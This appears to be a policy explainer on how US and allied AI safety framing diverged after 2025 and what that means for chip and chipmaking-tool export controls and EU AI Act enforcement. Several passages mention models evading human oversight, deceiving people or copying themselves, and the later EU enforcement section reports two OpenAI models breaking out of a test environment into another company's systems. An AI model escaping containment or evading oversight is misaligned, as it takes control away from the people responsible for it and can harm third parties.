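# The Split over AI Safety Language between Washington and Its Allies since 2025, and Its Effect on Chip Controls

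## How allied controls on chips and chipmaking tools work

Export controls on AI chips are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before selling certain processors, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has built the most extensive set, aimed at China, and has pressed its allies to build their own. At first Washington and its allies described AI in much the same way, as a technology whose dangers governments should manage together, and several of them founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States dropped that language and began to present AI as a race to be won. The European Union, Japan and South Korea kept the institutions they had built. The United States organises the chip controls, but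 the governments that speak most about AI safety hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. Whether the difference in language matters for the controls depends a good deal on how the controls work.

### What it takes to make an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor designed to do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. These calculations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Manufacturers build the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, etching equipment removes material along the pattern, and deposition equipment lays down a new film of metal or insulator. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength, produce the next finest.

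Few firms can build this equipment because the tolerances are so tight. Some deposition machines add material a fraction of an atomic layer at a time, according to the explanatory text of *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the chip controls. The rule also sorts immersion machines by how accurately they align one pattern on top of another, with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

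A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked and packaged next to the processor. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), almost every advanced chip for AI data centres contains this memory, and China's home-grown AI chips depend on imports of it.

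American firms such as Nvidia lead in designing AI chips but depend on allies for much of what is needed to make them. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the chokepoints, where a buyer has few or no other suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and it relies on optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, has roughly half of the world's capacity for DRAM, the memory used in high-bandwidth stacks. Japan's strength is spread across more machines and more firms, including Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric and Ulvac, which DigiTimes named as affected by Japan's controls. The tools Japan restricted in 2023 are a fair guide to where its firms matter. According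 to the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024), 11 of the 23 types are for deposition, four for lithography and three for etching, and the rest are for cleaning, heat treatment and inspection.

### Licences, lists and the reach of US law

An export licence is a government's permission for a sale abroad. A control list describes, in technical terms, the goods that need one. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that Americans may not supply without a licence, whether or not the goods are sensitive. These rules do not formally ban sales, so their effect depends largely on how officials treat licence applications. Allen and Goldston describe the general US policy on controlled chips bound for China up to early 2025 as a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement a ban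 in practice.

Allied governments mostly take their export control lists from international regimes, mainly the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on which military and dual-use goods need licences. Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the founding document forbids controls aimed at a particular state. Washington therefore could not use it to restrict exports to China in 2022, and allies that wanted to join in had to use national law. The Netherlands used an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states add goods to their own lists for reasons of public security, and Japan used a foreign trade act of 1949. Both countries' controls apply to all destinations, so officials decide whether to allow exports to China when they review licence applications. Taiwan is a partial exception because it restricts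 12 categories of wafer-making equipment specifically for China.

The EU cannot impose uniform controls of this kind. It can require member states to license exports of listed goods, but it cannot stop them from approving every application. European policy on chip tools therefore depends mostly on the Dutch government, even though much of Europe's talk about AI safety comes from Brussels.

No ally has a real counterpart to the foreign direct product rule, through which Washington claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or components. When Japan began in 2019 to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, where Japanese export law did not apply. Allen and Goldston, who take the case from a World Bank analysis, expect the same weakness in the allied chip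 controls.

Under the December 2024 version of the US rule, a chipmaking tool built outside the United States can fall under US law if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product, or if it contains a part, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind. The last condition is very broad because US-derived equipment is so common in chip factories that the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes every chip in the world was made with some of it. A single chip in a tool is enough to raise the presumption. But the rule covers only specified tools, and only when they are going to China, another country under a US arms embargo, or particular companies on the Entity List. It also largely exempts exporters in a set of listed countries, and for some of the most advanced tools it exempts exporters in any country with equivalent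 controls.

ASML's NXT:1980i is an older immersion DUV scanner that the Dutch export controls of 2023 left out. US controls did not cover it either, because they exempted foreign goods with less than 25 percent American content, the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips (2023) reported. In October 2023 Washington cut that threshold to zero for lithography machines of this class if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips, so a single American part was enough to bring such a sale under US controls. Several Dutch members of parliament objected, and the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied that the cabinet did not oppose the rule but that "this should be tackled in a much more European way", according to Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023).

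The US rule exempted machines that the exporting country put on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government listed ASML machines that the US rule covered, so ASML began applying for those export licences in The Hague instead of Washington. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a "technical change" with no expected effect on its finances. The Netherlands gained a control, but mainly the decision moved from US officials to Dutch ones. Washington had covered the machines under its "de minimis" rule, which sets a threshold for US content, and not under the foreign direct product rule. Press reports, including the one in Bits&Chips, tend to use the latter name for both, and the 2024 version of that rule, which counts chips inside a machine, made the two more alike. The MATCH Act, a US bill of April 2026, would give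 allies 150 days to make much the same choice between adopting their own controls and falling under US ones.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2025

The governments concerned gave security as their reason for nearly all of the following steps.

- October 2022: the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and of the tools for making advanced chips, to China as a whole.
- March 2023: the Netherlands and Japan announce controls on chipmaking tools, after a reported three-way deal with Washington.
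- July 2023: Japan's controls on 23 types of tool take effect on the 23rd, two months after the trade ministry issued them, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* records.
- September 2023: the Dutch controls take effect on the 1st, following the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).
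- October 2023: the United States extends its chip controls to the slightly slower processors that Nvidia had gone on selling to China, and its tool controls to more equipment, including ASML's older immersion machines.
- July 2024: Germany adds equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list.
- September 2024: the Netherlands takes over the licensing of the older immersion machines. Japan adds scanning electron microscopes and the technology for a new transistor design.
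- December 2024: the United States adds 24 types of tool, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, widens the foreign direct product rule, and puts 140 more names on the Entity List, in the summary of the law firm Thompson Hine.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security tightens the checks that contract chipmakers must run on their customers, a few months after analysts had found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip. The Netherlands announces licences for further tools, including measuring and testing equipment, from 1 April. Japan proposes 21 more items.

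South Korea is missing from this list. In the summer of 2024 it changed its trade law so that the government could control goods not covered by the established international regimes. Allen and Goldston reported in March 2025 that, unlike the Netherlands and Japan, it had not yet imposed such controls on advanced chip technology. It did adopt controls on 21 items, including quantum computers and 3D printing, that had come out of discussions within the regimes, according to Asia Business Daily. Korea also requires government approval for exports of certain "national core" technologies, but under a law meant mainly to protect industrial secrets.

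Washington did not regard South Korea's controls as equivalent to its own. In September 2024 it dropped licence requirements on certain advanced technologies for countries with matching controls, but left South Korea off the list, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls*. In December 2024 it applied the foreign direct product rule to Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, so US rather than Korean controls restricted sales of that memory to China.

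Korea did have some chip controls of its own. According to the Korean law firm BKL, the country's control list already included high-performance computing chips, but only those that passed thresholds for both processing performance and connection speed. A proposed amendment would revise that entry and widen the controls on chips and chipmaking tools. However, the entry covers finished processors, while Korea's leverage in the supply chain is in memory.

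Allies also have financial reasons to resist controls. Samsung and SK Hynix put more than $20 billion into Chinese plants around 2020 and 2021, and about 60 percent of Korea's chip exports in 2022 went to customers in China, including firms like Apple that assemble their products there. The Netherlands and Japan extended their controls in early 2025. Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reported that Korea's trade security agency judged that the change would have a limited effect on Korean industry and might even open opportunities. When one ally restricts exports, another ally's companies can win those sales, which is a large part of why Washington wants them all to move together.

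### Measuring coordination

Chip coordination means that several governments apply controls with similar scope, timing and enforcement. A government that says it has aligned with Washington may have done so on only one of the three.

Japan's 2023 list of controlled chipmaking tools was meant to align with the American controls of October 2022, and its scope came fairly close. But US rules also barred Americans from helping advanced chip production in China without a licence, even where the equipment was wholly foreign, and the Entity List cut off named Chinese chipmakers. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal with the Dutch and Japanese included neither kind of restriction, so their companies could keep supplying items and services that American competitors could not.

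Japan's controls came more than nine months after those of the United States, and Chinese firms used the time to buy tools. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. The totals include tools that were not about to need a licence, so some of the increase may be ordinary expansion, but the approaching deadlines probably contributed.

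Enforcement is the hardest of the three to see from outside. Japan did not adopt the American presumption of denial, and around half of its sales of chipmaking tools still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. That figure does not show how strict the licensing was, because it does not separate listed tools from unlisted ones. Case-by-case review can also be strict. The Dutch use it too, and around the end of 2023 they partly revoked a licence they had already granted for two of ASML's more advanced immersion machines. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), this affected "a small number of customers in China".

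## What changed in Washington's AI language in 2025

A government can turn away from AI safety in its language, its institutions or its rules, and it can change one without changing the others. The US government clearly changed its language. Its AI safety institution kept much of its work but lost some of its purpose. How far the rules changed depends a good deal on how one reads the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

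Washington's language matters here as safety framing, meaning the reasons a government gives in public for caring about AI risk. Two different rationales can lead a government to control chips. The catastrophic-risk rationale is that advanced AI could cause mass harm no matter who builds it, so governments should restrict or monitor what goes into it. The rivalry rationale is that governments should keep chips from China because China would gain militarily or economically from having them.

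### Words: Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

In November 2023 the United States joined the EU and 27 other countries, including China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that countries should address them together. On this account, the danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of the builder's nationality. The participants promised research, testing and policies that each country would design for itself, but they did not promise any restrictions.

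The texts from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, are more specific. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources collects them in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The EU and ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in Paris.

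By then Donald Trump was president, and Vice-President JD Vance spoke for the United States. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told delegates on 11 February that he would talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, which had been the theme of the Bletchley summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. He also cast doubt on safety talk, saying that the firms asking most loudly for regulation were often those already ahead in the market.

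*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of risk-averse, European-style regulation. Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, shared some of Vance's worry about industry capture, and wrote that he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. But he pointed out that company staff kept raising the alarm about catastrophic risks even though they had little incentive to do so under the new administration.

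Much of what Vance attacked had little to do with catastrophe. The two European laws he named were the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Near the end of the speech, he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre and called such weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" and tools of liberty in the right ones. He then put AI among the "things that could be conceived of as dangerous". This is the closest the speech comes to a theory of AI risk, and it differs from Bletchley's because it makes the danger depend on who holds the technology.

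Vance also justified chip controls on grounds of rivalry. He promised to protect American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse, to work with allies to "strengthen and extend these protections", and to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities. He was therefore asking allies for help with chip controls in the same speech in which he dismissed safety talk. He added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

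The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which said little about safety. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international governance. The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on work. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and pledged to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The declaration does not use the word "catastrophic" or mention the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

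The Canadian copy of the summit statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs. China signed, and so did the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which hold the parts of the chip supply chain that Washington most needs. Their signatures do not show that they were taking sides against Vance. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states' delegations had voted for endorsement by 6 February, five days before he spoke.

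The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no reasons for refusing. CSIS reported that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerns catastrophic risk, so the refusal is good evidence that Washington no longer wanted to manage AI jointly with other governments, but rather weak evidence of how dangerous it thought AI was.

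Britain also refused to sign, but its stated objection was nearly the opposite. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote in a July 2025 letter to another member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration. But Britain had found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it, and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

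Some observers doubted this explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed Britain's refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. That may well be right, but the British government said it wanted more in the declaration about the dangers of AI.

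The summit's hosts had also changed their language. President Macron wanted the summit to focus on investment and adoption. CSIS observed that he described a European model for AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and protecting children, whereas Brussels had long spoken of rights, safety and trustworthiness. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also spoke optimistically. The Oxford institute welcomed the declaration because it moved away from talk of existential threats. By February 2025, talk of catastrophe had faded on both sides of the Atlantic. The two sides differed more clearly over whether governments should set the terms for AI together. DW reported that Macron called for less red tape but still argued for regulation to make AI trustworthy.

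### Institutions: the renamed safety institute

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains the new mandate. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) briefly describes the old one, and the Seoul texts record how the United States and its partners intended to address severe risks, partly through such institutes. Comparing the old and new mandates is approximate because the Seoul texts state shared intentions and are not the American institute's charter.

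| | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand and define AI risks, and offer guidance on reducing them | Evaluate and enhance US innovation in commercial AI, while keeping it secure to national security standards |
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
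| Models to examine | Frontier models developed at home | American models and those of adversaries, including backdoors and foreign influence in the latter |
| Dealings with companies | Guidance, and dialogue with developers | Voluntary agreements and standards, as industry's main contact in government |
| Work abroad | Share test data and practices with other institutes, and help write common testing guidelines | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure US dominance of AI standards |

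The testing work changed least. Weapons risks appear on both sides of the table, and the new centre would keep examining models with their developers' consent. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie accordingly presented the reform as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

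The new mandate has a shorter list of dangers, and its examples leave out models that deceive people or escape control. The phrase "such as" allows for these risks, but "demonstrable" makes it hard to include any that nobody has yet demonstrated. The Seoul ministers had also wanted more empirical data on loss of control, and they treated the shortage of data as a reason to gather more.

The American centre's international work changed most. In Seoul, governments had described their institutes as partners that would pool methods and evidence. Under Lutnick's mandate, the centre would represent US interests against foreign regulation, which could include regulation by its partners' own governments. The centre, founded to study AI risks, would also collaborate regularly with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the chip controls. Lutnick's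 statement gives no detail about what the two offices would do together.

Lutnick justified the renaming by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the same statement, he promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". A month later he went further and saw the renaming as a pivot from a policy of long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first.

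The new name alone is poor evidence for either view. Britain had renamed its body the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, while complaining that the summit's declaration said too little about security. The change in the centre's work abroad supports Carvao's reading better than the removal of "safety" from its name does.

### Rules: the AI Action Plan

Trump had already rescinded the main American policy on AI risk, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" suggests that most of the regime had yet to arrive. The plan itself consists largely of recommended actions for federal agencies, so it shows what the administration intended to do more than what the law required.

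The introduction says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and that it is imperative that "the United States and its allies win this race". It later also describes a need to prevent misuse and theft of advanced technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

The deletions that the White House ordered by name in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, were narrow, and none targeted a measure against mass-casualty attacks or loss of control. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The Bletchley participants had also worried about disinformation. Federal agencies were to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, although states could still pass "prudent laws". The Federal Trade Commission's past cases were to be reviewed for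 theories of liability that weighed on AI.

Several parts of the plan deal with exactly those dangers:

- **Model evaluations.** CAISI would test frontier models, with their developers, for risks including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted this enforced, and did not want to rely on voluntary attestation.
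- **Interpretability and control.** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on understanding how models reach their outputs, controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack.

The last item closely resembles a passage in the Bletchley text, where participants wrote that the capabilities of frontier models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The White House likewise wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. The Bletchley participants saw this as a reason for countries to study the risks together, while the plan treats it as an obstacle for American research to remove so that AI can be used in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake".

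The White House criticized international governance bodies but did not propose to leave them. In its plan, it wrote that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and two internet and telecommunications bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to use these bodies to argue for innovation and American values and against authoritarian influence. The law firm Davis Polk therefore expected the United States to participate actively. Still, the American position had changed considerably since Seoul fourteen months earlier, when the United States joined other leaders in supporting a code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The plan does not single out that code, but its criticism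 of vague codes could easily apply to it.

### What the plan asked of allies

The plan is more demanding on chips than on almost anything else. It justifies the controls solely on grounds of rivalry, arguing that AI computing power brings economic strength and new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries is a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". The White House wanted location checks on advanced chips and new controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking tools, many of which neither the United States nor its allies restricted.

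The White House wrote that Washington should "encourage partners and allies to follow U.S. controls, and not backfill". Backfilling means selling a customer what American firms may no longer sell. The White House said the United States should use the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs", duties on a country's goods because of its dealings with a third party, against allies that backfilled. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reads the passage as a threat meant to stop allied companies from taking over orders when Washington imposes controls alone. The rule already existed, but the tariffs would tie chip controls to the rest of an ally's trade with the United States.

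Under the recommended actions, officials were to draw up a diplomatic strategy to "induce key allies" to adopt matching export controls across the supply chain. They were also to stop relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies and build agreements among smaller groups of countries, which would avoid the delays of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The agreements were to cover existing American controls and "all future controls", so the White House wanted allies to commit to restrictions not yet written.

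The administration also wanted to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as a move from restricting American technology abroad to promoting it, which Trump had foreshadowed by rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's January 2025 scheme for controlling AI chips worldwide. Later practice did not always match the plan's firm position on China. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute called that position direct and complained that export-control policy had since drifted from it.

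### How much of a turn it was

The plan contains neither the word "catastrophe" nor the phrase "AI safety", but in it the White House told its own agency to test for the danger of an AI-assisted biological attack. Such an attack could be a catastrophe, and biotechnology was one of the fields that most worried the Bletchley participants. The plan is therefore evidence that Washington did not simply abandon safety in 2025.

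One reading is that the substance of AI safety policy survived under the name of security. The evidence for this is solid but limited. The same office inside NIST would keep testing models for the most serious misuse, the government would pay for research on controlling AI systems, and the proposed rule on DNA orders was firmer than anything agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. This reading also makes the executive order and model restrictions of June 2026 less surprising, since the administration had never ruled out that American models could be dangerous.

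The other reading is that Washington stopped paying attention to risks common to all countries. The evidence for this is less in the tests themselves than in the reasons given for them. The White House wanted to examine American models partly because their risks were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess. It therefore treated a danger in an American system as an early warning of the same danger in a Chinese one. At Bletchley, governments would have treated that danger as a problem for everyone, including China, and a reason to share the findings. CAISI's new mandate also supports this reading, because it emphasizes adversaries' models and opposing foreign regulation.

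Some common ground with allies remained, and the second reading goes too far if it denies this. The plan's biosecurity section describes the threat as "malicious actors" of any nationality, and the White House called it essential to work with allies so that other countries adopt the screening too. But that cooperation concerns DNA suppliers. The plan contains no similar proposal to limit or monitor large-scale computing on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous in anyone's hands, including American hands.

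The first reading therefore describes the testing better, and the second better describes the case Washington made to its allies, which is what matters for chip controls. The new language did not weaken the American demand for those controls, which if anything grew and was backed by tariffs. But Washington based its request to restrict chipmaking tools only on an argument about China, so a Dutch or Japanese minister who worried about AI catastrophe would have found nothing in it that addressed that worry.

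## What Europe, Japan and South Korea kept

American warnings of AI catastrophe would help win support for chip controls only if allied governments shared the worry. An institute's name is weak evidence that they do. Better evidence is what the law lets officials do, how many staff they have, and whether their mandate names dangers such as AI-assisted weapons or models that escape human control. By these measures, the EU has a real regulatory system for the most powerful models, South Korea has a much milder version, and Japan relies mostly on advice. Britain has no comparable law but runs a large testing programme.

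### The European Union: duties that begin at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because the Act treats these models as a source of "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large-scale harm involved: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of that list fits the catastrophic-risk rationale well. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether it is American, Chinese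 or European.

The Act uses training computation to decide which models probably belong in this group. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach it.

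Computation is a rough proxy for danger, so the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code in 2025 thought that the threshold would soon need to change. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the code for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act current on 27 July 2026.

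The EU measures computing power for safety reasons, and its threshold does not limit how much anyone may buy or use. A developer that crosses the threshold has to assess and reduce risks, but can still train larger models on as many chips as it can get.

### What the safety code requires

The Act gives little detail on how a company should assess a systemic risk, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that follows the code gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. As Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), a company outside the code still has to obey the Act and can expect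 more requests for information.

The code's safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework for managing risk and to apply it before releasing a model. The company must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it works out scenarios in which the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. If the risk is above the limit, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before release.

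Companies choose those limits themselves, which is an obvious weakness. But CSET considers the chapter considerably more rigorous than the industry's existing practice, because a company that sets its limits in advance cannot quietly relax them when a launch is near. CSET is more critical of the secrecy, since companies send detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish summaries only under limited conditions. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether the process changes any decisions.

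### How far enforcement has gone

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calls these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

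The European Commission did not plan to use its enforcement powers often. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls talks with companies about compliance its "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August". But the powers took effect at an awkward moment for the companies. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that OpenAI had confirmed in late July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

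On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already talking to the office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded companies that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

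In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first real test of the rules, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. On 5 December the Chinese outlet Yicai, citing American reports, wrote in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. Four months after its powers took effect, the AI Office had asked many questions and threatened severe measures but had not yet opened a formal case.

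The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan put the safety unit at 36. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had asked for 100. They had also urged the Commission to copy Britain's way of hiring, with its own headhunters, unusually high pay and quick decisions. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

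### Europe's turn towards competitiveness

While it prepared to enforce these rules, the EU was loosening others. By the Paris summit in February 2025, European leaders already appeared to be having second thoughts about strict AI laws, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, usually called the AI omnibus. According to the text, in a document held by the Council of the EU, the proposal is part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden.

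Parliament approved the amended version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it took effect on 27 July. The main change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. The National Law Review reported that the rules for most of these systems would apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products such as machinery, they will apply from August 2028.

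These systems can treat people unfairly or injure them, but they are not what people usually mean by catastrophic AI. The omnibus kept the duties on the most advanced models and in some ways strengthened the office that enforces them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the AI Office gained inspection powers and sole authority over more systems built on general-purpose models, and that the Commission must give it adequate resources. The EU therefore made concessions to business mainly on ordinary product regulation and kept the part of the law that deals with catastrophe.

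Pressure for growth could still affect how officials use the powers that remain. During negotiations over the omnibus, members of parliament proposed that the AI Office promote innovation and competitiveness, as well as fundamental rights, when it enforces the Act, according to an earlier summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Promotion is already much of the office's work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, of which only one has AI safety in its name, while others work on robotics, innovation and AI in health. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by November 2026 campaigners were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, which suggests that the campaigners did not take it for granted.

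### Japan: advice without penalties

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute studies how to evaluate AI systems and publishes guides for companies, including one on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It cannot license a model, demand access to one or take one off the market. At the end of 2025 it had only about 30 staff, although the government wanted to expand it considerably and saw the British institute as an example to follow.

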